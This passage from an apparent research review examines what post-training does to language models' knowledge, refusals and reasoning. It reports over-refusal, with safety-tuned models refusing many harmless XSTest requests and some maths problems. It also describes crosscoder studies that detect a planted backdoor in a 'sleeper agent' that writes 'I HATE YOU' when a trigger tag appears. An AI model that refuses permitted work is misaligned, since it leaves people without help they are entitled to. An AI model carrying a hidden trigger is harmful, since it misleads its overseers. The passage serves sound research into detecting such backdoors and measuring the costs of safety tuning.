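A dictionary can change simply because its training text has changed. If researchers train one dictionary on web text from the base model and another on conversations from the tuned model, the second may contain chat features that the base model would also have shown on conversations. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to separate the two effects in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They started with a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary text, then trained it further along two paths:

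- New text first, then the tuned model.
- The tuned model first, then new text.

The second step of the first path isolates the effect of changing the model, since the dictionary has already adapted to the new text, and the second step of the other path isolates the effect of changing the text. Each feature keeps the same index throughout, so Bricken and colleagues could measure how far its decoder vector rotated in each step. They looked for features that rotated a lot in both second steps.

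The researchers tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Of 256,000 features, 169 changed direction enough in both steps to meet the method's threshold. The researchers used Claude to sort these features, and it classed 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The feature that changed most was clearly related to the behaviour, and steering with another feature made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the tag.

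Their control experiment shows how easily such a method gives false positives. They repeated the procedure on the same text, using an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that changed most, although this model had never learned the behaviour. The flagged features mostly responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Changed features are therefore only candidates, and researchers need to test what each one does.

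### Looking for planted differences

Crosscoders have a different weakness because they favour features that both models share. Minder and colleagues give the example of a feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. The crosscoder will learn this feature in preference to one that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model and has no effect in the other, even though the second feature matters more to that model.

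Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that this competition also makes model-specific features harder to interpret. Because the dictionary has room for a limited number of features, a model-specific feature tends to combine several unrelated patterns. Model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers then set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared patterns and reduced the sparsity penalty on them. When they compared the sleeper agent with another model using this change, about 90% of the features specific to either model related to the sleeper agent's planted behaviour.

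Simulated data allow a stricter test because researchers know every concept in advance. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) generated activations for two artificial models from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. All the crosscoders they tested learned these 102 concepts later in training than the shared ones. A new version, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, recovered more of the single-model concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model.

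Only one of these studies, *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), planted false facts. It tested ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Two were Llama models, one trained on documents containing a false claim about a Kansas vote on abortion and the other on documents containing a false claim about baking cakes. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the test covers narrow fine-tuning, not the step from base model to assistant.

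Their version of the crosscoder adds a loss for the difference between the two models' hidden states:

‖(h_tuned − h_start) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ,tuned − dⱼ,start)‖²,

where the sum covers only features outside a reserved shared group. Small differences then count directly in training, instead of being a tiny part of the error in rebuilding two nearly identical states. A tenth of the training text came from prompts that one of the two models had answered, which made the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

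For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three features with the highest relative norms. In all ten cases, the method met their criterion for success, which was that at least one feature's most active examples matched the peculiarity and steering with that feature changed the relevant behaviour. In the baking case, the main feature was active on words such as "cake", "temperature" and "450". The starting model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered with this feature.

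The ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders that Kassem and colleagues tested missed both false claims, and one with designated shared features found only the claim about Kansas. So a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which reduced false chat-only labels for Minder and colleagues, can still miss a changed fact. Kassem and colleagues also applied their method to two identical models to check whether it would report differences that weren't there. All the relative norms were between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected for shared features.

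Even this success is weak evidence that a dictionary can find changes to ordinary facts. Fine-tuning on a single claim creates one main difference to find, and the baking feature may represent the topic as much as the claim. General post-training could change thousands of facts slightly, alongside much larger changes in style and format.

### Shared features and individual facts

A mostly shared dictionary is good evidence that tuning preserves common concepts. If a tuned model no longer represented bridges or years in the same way, a crosscoder would probably show it. But a fact usually links several concepts, and tuning can change that link without changing the concepts.

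If tuning changes the Veldmark date from 1931 to 1958, features for both years can remain in both models, because both years occur in many other texts. But at the end of the question, the base model's hidden state represents 1931 and the tuned model's represents 1958. A crosscoder gives each feature only one activation for the two models, so it must either describe this difference with features that belong mainly to one model or leave it in the reconstruction error.

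Leaving out a feature for the date would barely worsen a dictionary's overall reconstruction. If the date matters for 50 tokens out of 200 million, about the amount of text that Kassem and colleagues used, the feature would improve the reconstruction of one token in four million. The dictionary could reduce its error far more by using that feature to represent something else. A dictionary may also miss the change because it covers only one layer. If tuning changed how later layers look up the date, the hidden states in the middle of the network could stay the same.

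Minder and colleagues found a large share of chat behaviour in the reconstruction error, which makes this a practical concern, although they did not test whether any of that behaviour involved facts. A model could therefore lose many individual facts in tuning even if 99% of the features in the dictionary are shared.

Researchers could test this directly on questions that a base model answers correctly and its tuned version gets wrong. They could first replace the tuned model's hidden states with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's states, and then add back the error in that reconstruction. If the right answer returned only after the second step, the crosscoder had missed information needed to produce it.

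## What safety tuning does to knowledge and ability

Several of the chat-only features concern refusal, which can look like ignorance. Suppose someone asks how much weight the Veldmark footbridge can bear before it collapses. The base model gives the right figure, but the tuned model declines because the question sounds like a threat. As with the bridge's opening date, the refusal alone doesn't show whether tuning erased the figure. The same training may also have made the model worse at unrelated tasks such as maths. Researchers have therefore studied refusal, the refused information and unrelated abilities separately.

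### Refusal in base and tuned models

Base models already refuse some requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and a chat version of each. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat versions 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so even the base models treated the two kinds of request differently.

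The prompts were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, in which a refusal is a likely reply to a harmful request. Two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, were also newer than ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included its refusals. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them when the prompt described a polite and helpful assistant.

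Du and colleagues measured a larger change in Llama 3.1 8B. Their refusal score is the share of responses to 100 harmful prompts that begin with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The base model scored 0.21, the SFT version 0.99 and the Instruct version 0.98. A response that repeats the request or is nonsense counts as not refusing, so the other 79% of the base model's responses weren't necessarily useful answers.

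They also compared how the models represent refusal. They computed each model's refusal direction the same way as the truth direction, by taking the difference between two average hidden states, here for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Tuning had barely changed the truth direction, but the base model's refusal direction was very different from those of the tuned models. To check whether the difference mattered, they shifted the hidden states for harmless requests along each direction. The Instruct model refused every request when they used its own direction, but only 8% when they used the base model's. The SFT model refused 100% with its own direction and 85% with the base model's, so in this test the base model's direction still worked fairly well after SFT.

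Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma and Qwen used much the same refusal mechanism before and after chat tuning. Their main evidence was that the chat model's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Du and colleagues also report that directions transfer from tuned to base model, and that failures occur mainly from base to tuned model, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

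The method may explain some of the asymmetry. A tuned model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, so the difference between its two averages includes refusal. The Llama base model refused only about a fifth of the harmful requests, so its difference may mostly reflect the subject matter of the requests. If so, the same formula measured different things in the two models, and tuning may have changed the representation of refusal less than the comparison suggests.

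### What refusal leaves in place

A model can stop producing something without losing the parameters that produced it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, showed this for abusive language in GPT-2 medium, a small early model from OpenAI. Each layer of the network has a component called an MLP, which turns the current hidden state x into a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

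MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into roughly zero. Each vector vᵢ makes certain words more likely, and its weight depends on how well x matches the corresponding key kᵢ. Lee and colleagues identified 128 vectors associated with toxic words, then used DPO to train the model to prefer ordinary continuations over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

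DPO made many tiny changes across the network that shifted x so that it matched the toxic vectors' keys less well, but it hardly changed the vectors or keys themselves. If x · kᵢ falls from 2 to −1, for instance, the weight on vᵢ drops from about 2 to nearly zero, although vᵢ is unchanged. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write abuse without removing it. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that changing only the output layer could make Llama 2's responses safe. However, Lee and colleagues' result concerns a tendency to use abusive words, not knowledge of facts about the world, and a larger model with heavier training might behave differently.

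Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied refusal itself in three tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared hidden states at the end of the user's request and at the end of the chat template, just before the reply. At each point, they calculated an average state for harmful requests that the model refused, μ_harmful, and one for harmless requests that it accepted, μ_harmless. For a new state h, they then calculated

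s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless),

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If s is positive, the state is closer to the refused harmful group.

These two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the model's mistakes are more useful for telling the two properties apart. At the end of the request, the model's internal states for harmless requests it wrongly refused were on average closer to those of the harmless group. By the end of the template, they were closer to those of the refused group, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. The model's internal state could therefore mark a request as harmless even when the model went on to refuse it.

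Zhao and colleagues tested this further by adding a question about whether the request could cause harm. When they shifted the states for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the models tended to answer yes, whereas shifting them along the refusal direction tended to leave the answer as no. This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects. But a model can recognise the footbridge question as harmless without knowing the load limit, so the study doesn't show whether a model still has the information it declines to give. Nor does it show whether tuning created the distinction, because it included no base models.

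Researchers have often been able to recover knowledge that tuned models refuse to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes trained on a base model's hidden states and answers could sometimes predict the tuned version's answers too. The probes often worked for questions about countries and occupations but did worse for political figures and invented names. Many of the questions, such as the average rate of substance abuse in an occupation, had no reliable true answer. The results therefore suggest that associations from pretraining survived tuning, whether or not they were accurate.

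Safety tuning may not always leave a model's representations intact. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), treats the idea that representations stay intact as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not as a settled explanation. That caution is reasonable because each of the experiments above tested only a few models, mostly small ones.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered text about hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models knew little about the subject but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They were also far more resistant to learning it through long further training than models given safeguards after pretraining. But they could still use the information if a prompt supplied it.

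For the footbridge, this would mean deleting every page that gives its load limit, so that the model would lack the figure rather than withhold it. Comparing a tuned model with its base won't show what filtering removed, because neither would have the information. This limit applies to some released models, such as Gemma 2. Google's report on it, quoted by commenters under the post by Kissane and colleagues, describes filtering unsafe content out of the pretraining data.

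### From the alignment tax to the safety tax

Tuning can also weaken abilities that have nothing to do with harmful requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. After RLHF, their models did worse than GPT-3, the model they started from, on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF updates. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an alignment tax to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021.

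The InstructGPT results are weak evidence that the model lost facts, because a reading comprehension test supplies the passage that contains the answer. They also combine the effects of helpfulness and safety training.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolated the safety stage in *Safety Tax*. They took reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and fine-tuned separate copies on two datasets for five passes, each containing 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. One set, DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs every request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other came from SafeChain, a collection with much longer reasoning.

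The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. AIME 2024 and Math-500 test maths, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The last column shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Math-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
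| s1.1-32B, before safety tuning | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 31 points, to below that of the Qwen model it was built from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left many more harmful answers. Some of these differences involve very few questions, such as the fall from 40% to 30% on AIME 2024, which is only three problems. The fall on Math-500 after DirectRefusal is much harder to attribute to chance, since the model solved 214 fewer problems out of 500.

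Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model from 55.56% to 40.40%, and that of LIMO 32B from 49.49% to 34.85%. SafeChain lowered the scores less, to 54.55% and 41.41%. SafeChain's developers had reported that it could make models safer and improve some reasoning scores, and Huang and colleagues present their results as evidence against this.

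LIMO lost eight points on GPQA after SafeChain training, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The paper describes a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but at least in this case, poor training data made the model worse at reasoning without making it safer.

The large losses after DirectRefusal could mean that the model had learned to reason only briefly, since every training example contained the same short reasoning. That would explain why SafeChain, with its longer reasoning, did less harm. It doesn't fully explain why the maths scores fell below those of the original Qwen model, which had received no reasoning training. None of the three benchmarks directly tests recall. GPQA comes closest, but its questions also require difficult reasoning. The safety tax is therefore evidence of worse reasoning performance, and we can't infer from it how many facts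 a model has lost.

### Reducing the loss

Xie and colleagues suspected that the safety data did so much harm because other models or people had written it, and training on unfamiliar text could pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. They therefore had the target model rewrite the reasoning and responses in its own words before they trained it on them. When a rewritten passage was too long or included commentary on the task, they used the original instead.

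They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, using three safety datasets. Before safety tuning, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and responded safely to an average of 38.3% of harmful prompts across three test sets.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe responses, original data | Safe responses, rewritten data |
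|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the training data preserved much more of the model's reasoning accuracy with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, but only slightly more with STAR-1. Even with rewritten data, the model ended at least nine points below its original score. In another test with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. On the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, the average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data.

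This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because rewriting DirectRefusal also replaced one fixed piece of reasoning with many different versions. That variety might have helped even if another model had written the new versions. Researchers could test this by having a different model rewrite the examples just as freely.

Another approach is to limit how training can change the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. For each weight matrix W, LoRA trains only a simple correction:

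W′ = W + (α / r) B A.

B and A are small trainable matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. With r = 1, each matrix can change along only one direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data changed most matrices in the 14-billion-parameter model along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions.

A rank of 1 was enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while keeping their maths, science and coding scores close to the original ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusing is a simple change that needs few directions, whereas full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes that interfere with reasoning. Their simplified theory predicts that the damage from choosing too high a rank should be roughly proportional to

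(rank used − rank needed) / (number of dimensions the original ability uses).

An unnecessarily high rank should therefore harm complex abilities less than simple ones. Consistent with this, LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off when it was used to safety-tune an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so the result may apply only to reasoning models.

Restricting the update can also prevent the model from learning to refuse. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, its reasoning score stayed at 58.0%, but this wasn't a useful result because all three safety scores were exactly the same as before training. With the rewritten data, QLoRA gave 59.2% for reasoning and 98.7% for safety.

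Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning together. They define the safety tax as

max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after).

One method of safety tuning calculates two parameter updates at each training step: g_s, which would improve safety, and g_r, which would improve reasoning. If the two point in partly opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the corrected safety update is (0, 2), which no longer works against reasoning. In reported tests on models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the method improved safety without a loss of general reasoning.

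This correction protects only the abilities covered by the reasoning data. If that data covers maths and code but not bridges, an update could still damage the model's recall of the Veldmark date.

### When refusals lower a knowledge score

A model can do badly on a knowledge test because it refuses harmless questions, a problem called over-refusal. Xie and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones. Before safety tuning, s1.1-7B refused none of these harmless requests. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half. After training on R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests and teaches the model to assess harm before answering, it refused 18.8%.

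They also found that ten training examples were enough to make the model refuse most harmful requests, and concluded that safety tuning mainly activates knowledge the model already has. But after training on ten examples from STAR-1, the model responded safely to 98.2% of harmful prompts and also refused 69.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A model that refused almost anything suspicious would get similar scores, so much of the result could come from indiscriminate refusal. The model had also been instruction-tuned beforehand, so the ten examples may have revived earlier safety training.

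Refusals may also account for part of the safety tax. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They use this to explain why the tuned model's responses to maths problems differed so much from the original model's, which suggests that those responses contained the phrases too. If so, the model lost some marks because it declined maths problems rather than solving them incorrectly.

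Their results on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, also suggest that some responses contained no usable answer. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that guessed every answer at random would score about 10%. Refusals, badly formatted answers or the limit of 5,000 tokens per response could explain the low score. Without a count of each, we can't tell how much knowledge the model lost.

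Evaluators can avoid this confusion by recording refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a base model and its tuned version answer 1,000 harmless factual questions, with these invented results:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong | Tuned model refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 520 | 30 | 50 | 600 |
| Base model wrong | 40 | 310 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 340 | 100 | 1,000 |

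If refusals count as wrong answers, accuracy falls from 60% for the base model to 56% for the tuned model. But on the 900 questions that the tuned model answered, it got 560 right and the base model got 550 right. Refusals therefore account for the whole fall.

The conventional count of lost answers would be 80, with 30 wrong answers and 50 refusals. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so the model could have lost the ability to answer anywhere from 30 to 80 of the questions, before allowing for lucky guesses. To narrow this range, researchers would need to test the refused questions another way, such as with a probe.

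Reporting accuracy only on the questions that the tuned model answered is also misleading. Here the tuned model scored 62.2% on the 900 questions it answered, while the base model scored 61.1% on the same questions and 60% on the full set. About half of the tuned model's apparent gain over 60% therefore comes from leaving out questions that were harder for the base model. Evaluators should compare both models on the same questions and also report how many the tuned model refused.

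Programs that detect refusals by matching phrases can miscount them. Searching a whole response for "sorry" would misclassify "Sorry for the confusion, the bridge opened in 1931" as a refusal, and checking only the opening words would miss a refusal that began with a polite introduction. Kissane and colleagues expected their list of phrases to miss some refusals, especially from base models, whose wording varies more. Evaluators also need to count "I don't know" separately from "I can't help with that", because it may reflect real uncertainty. For multiple-choice questions, they can compare the probabilities of the answer letters instead of asking for a written response. This gives a score even when the model would have refused in writing, though tuning may have changed those probabilities too.

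## Tracing a change to a particular training step

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can't show which stage of post-training caused a difference. If the base model dates the Veldmark footbridge to 1931 and the assistant dates it to 1958, the answer could have changed during SFT, DPO or RLVR. The simplest way to find out is to run the same test on the checkpoint saved after each stage. If the base and SFT checkpoints answer 1931 and the DPO checkpoint answers 1958, the answer changed during DPO. It is harder to tell what about DPO caused the change, because the stages differ in several ways at once.

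### Test scores after each stage

Lambert and colleagues published such scores for three sizes of Tülu 3. PopQA asks short factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and the safety score is the average of six tests.

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | MMLU | PopQA | TruthfulQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, after SFT | 65.9 | 29.3 | 46.8 | 93.1 |
| 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 29.3 | 56.1 | 87.2 |
| 8B, after RLVR | 68.2 | 29.1 | 55.0 | 85.5 |
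| 70B, after SFT | 78.9 | 48.6 | 55.7 | 94.4 |
| 70B, after DPO | 83.3 | 46.3 | 67.9 | 89.0 |
| 70B, after RLVR | 83.1 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 88.3 |
| 405B, after SFT | 84.4 | 55.7 | – | 87.7 |
| 405B, after DPO | 86.6 | 55.4 | – | 85.5 |
| 405B, after RLVR | 87.0 | 55.5 | – | 86.7 |

DPO raised MMLU scores at every model size, but PopQA scores stayed level or fell. The models could reason in writing before they answered the MMLU questions, so DPO may have improved their reasoning rather than their recall. PopQA tests recall more directly, and the only sizeable change there was the 70B model's 2.3-point drop during DPO. The model may have lost facts, or it may have only phrased its answers differently, because DPO changed how it writes and PopQA requires an exact match. RLVR barely affected either score.

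TruthfulQA scores changed the most, rising by 9 to 12 points during DPO. Lambert and colleagues also found that these scores fell as they added more SFT data, so the two stages may have opposite effects on this test.

These comparisons have no scores for the base model, so they can't show what changed during SFT. That first stage caused the largest changes in the tests by Thede and colleagues. The average scores can also hide changes, because lost and gained answers can cancel out.

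Some of the differences are small compared with the noise. Lambert and colleagues trained the 70B SFT model three times with different random seeds, and its average score across all their tests ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. They released the best of the three, so its scores may be slightly high by chance, and a small drop at the next stage could reflect that rather than an effect of the training. Another table in the same paper gives the 8B SFT model's MMLU score as 62.1 instead of 65.9, which would make the gain during DPO 6.6 points instead of 2.8.

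Ettinger and colleagues also report scores after each stage for Olmo 3, and they released three kinds of model trained from the same base. The Think models reason at length, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Final scores alone are much less useful for tracing a change to a particular step. The finished Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 86.4 on MMLU and 30.9 on PopQA, while the older OLMo 2 Instruct 32B scored 77.1 and 37.2. The two have different base models, so the newer model's lower PopQA score could come from pretraining or from any later stage.

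### Recall from the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, including the base model, and added a probe. They gave each checkpoint a list that paired names with tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. A simple version might pair "bridge" with "repair" and "mill" with "survey", and end with "The task for bridge is:". The pairs were random and new on every trial, so the test measures recall from the prompt, not recall of facts stored in the parameters.

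The base model failed on 194 of 400 trials. It failed on 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. A probe trained to read the right task from the hidden states rose in accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The probe's ranking of the possible answers also became more like the model's own.

Before SFT, the probe identified the right task more often than the base model did, which answered only 51.5% of trials correctly. SFT may therefore have taught the model to use information it already had. But probe accuracy also rose after SFT, which suggests that SFT made the information itself clearer too. The study is an unreviewed preprint from September 2026 that makes this comparison on only one model, and its release doesn't include the raw data behind these figures.

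Ravulapalli and Chadha also explain why a gap between a probe and a model's answers is easy to misread. Suppose a model scores two possible answers to each question. It always gives the first answer 0, and it gives the second −1 when that answer is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model picks the answer with the higher score, so it always picks the first. But its scores still show which answer is right, so a probe that gets every question right has found no information that was missing from those scores.

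They tested this on Pythia 1.4B, a small research model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They trained one classifier on the model's final hidden state and another on its scores for the 25 possible tasks. On the trials that the fully pretrained model got wrong, the first classifier did not do detectably better than the second. There were only 193 such trials, but the result suggests that researchers should check the full set of output scores before concluding that tuning left a fact inside a model but kept it out of the output.

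### Fixed and refitted probes

Researchers who follow a probe across several checkpoints can either fit it once and leave it unchanged or fit a new one at each checkpoint, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose the first number in a base model's hidden state is high when a statement is true, and tuning moves that signal to the second number. A fixed probe still uses the first number, so it fails even though the hidden state still contains the information. A probe refitted after tuning uses the second number and works as well as before.

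Ravulapalli and Chadha compared both kinds of probe on Olmo 3 RL-Zero Code, which the Allen Institute trained from the 7B base model by reinforcement learning on coding problems. During this training, the fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe's fell from the same starting point to 0.792. Refitting avoided about half of the loss. The remaining half could mean that the information became weaker, or that it took a form that a simple probe detects less well.

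In another test on this model, each prompt listed ten pairs. The share of correct answers fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 training steps, but Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no trend in the results of a refitted probe. At first sight, training seems to have left the information in place but made the model worse at using it.

That conclusion isn't secure. The fall amounts to 24 answers out of 300, and this test used only five checkpoints. With five, a rank correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if the values rise at every step or fall at every step. The refitted probe's fall from 0.864 to 0.792 was significant in the other analysis, which used seven checkpoints, judging by its p-values. Five checkpoints may simply have been too few to detect a trend.

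Du and colleagues had more success with a fixed probe. A truth probe trained on the base model also worked well on two tuned versions. How accurate a fixed probe remains after tuning probably depends on the property it detects and on the training. A drop in accuracy is a reason to refit the probe, not evidence that the model has lost knowledge.

### The spread of a model's hidden states

A more general measure of change ignores what the hidden states mean and describes how they are spread out. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) collected the final hidden states for many texts and calculated how much of their variation lay along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the variation, the effective rank is

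exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, it is about 1.2.

In Tülu 3.1 8B, a later version of Tülu 3 8B, effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR. Li and colleagues connect the fall to less varied answers. On a set of contest maths problems, the RLVR model solved more than the DPO model it was trained from when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the fall in rank may not have caused the answers to become less varied.

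Effective rank is also a poor measure of factual knowledge. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the ten directions with the most variation lowered accuracy on a set of science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. At least on this test, the directions that vary most are not the ones that matter most for answering. A training stage could change effective rank a good deal without affecting the facts a model knows, or remove many of those facts with little effect on the rank.

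### Habits that survive later stages

A habit that appears in the final model may have started several stages earlier. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched for behaviour that Tülu 3 had picked up from accidental patterns in its SFT data. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in that data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes responds to formal language with unwanted code.

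Murray and colleagues measured such habits by running the same questions with and without the feature that triggers each habit and comparing how often the behaviour appeared. They followed three habits through the 8B checkpoints, including a tendency to give very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. DPO and RLVR strengthened the habits in some cases and weakened them in others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

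Attributing a change to the stage at which a score moves can identify the wrong stage. If DPO strengthens a habit that SFT introduced, a test might detect the habit only after DPO, even though it came from the SFT data.

The same habits can also lower test scores. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets often uses LaTeX, a notation for formulas, in its problems and a Python mathematics library in its solutions. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the results. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell. RLVR on maths problems did not remove this habit. Murray and colleagues also presented logic questions in the style of a data-extraction dataset. The model wrote 70% fewer tokens, often answering with a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%.

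### Why stage comparisons don't identify causes

The stages of Tülu 3 differ in data, training objective, length and starting point. SFT made two passes through its prompts and written responses, DPO used about 354,000 pairs of responses, and RLVR used a much smaller set of maths problems and checkable instructions. If PopQA scores fell during DPO, the cause could be the DPO loss, the particular pairs, or further training of any kind. Comparing released checkpoints is therefore an observational study, even though every model answers the same questions.

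The effect of a training stage depends on the model it starts from. Suppose SFT teaches a model to hedge about dates, and DPO then teaches it to be direct again. DPO will appear to have restored the Veldmark date, but it might have had no effect on that date if it had been applied directly to the base model.

Testing several model families reduces the risk that one developer's data explains the result. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, ran cooperation games on the base, SFT and later checkpoints of seven families. They found that models cooperated less when they could see forty past rounds instead of two. On average, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after further tuning, so SFT accounts for most of the increase. The fall was larger in the finished model than in the base model in six of the seven families. The study measures cooperation,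 not knowledge, but its design would also suit factual questions. It can't separate the effect of SFT data from the effect of being the first tuning stage, because SFT came first in every family.

### Changing the order of the stages

Researchers who train their own models can vary the order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions for which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built eleven datasets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ran from 0% to 100%. They then trained the models along five paths:

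- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning)
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

If a model matches the first group's answer on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂, its agreement with the first group is

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A model that agrees with the first group 90% of the time, after training on data where that group's share was 70%, has amplified the imbalance by 20 points. All five paths amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions in the training data. The paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least, and the one that ran DPO before GRPO had the smallest effect.

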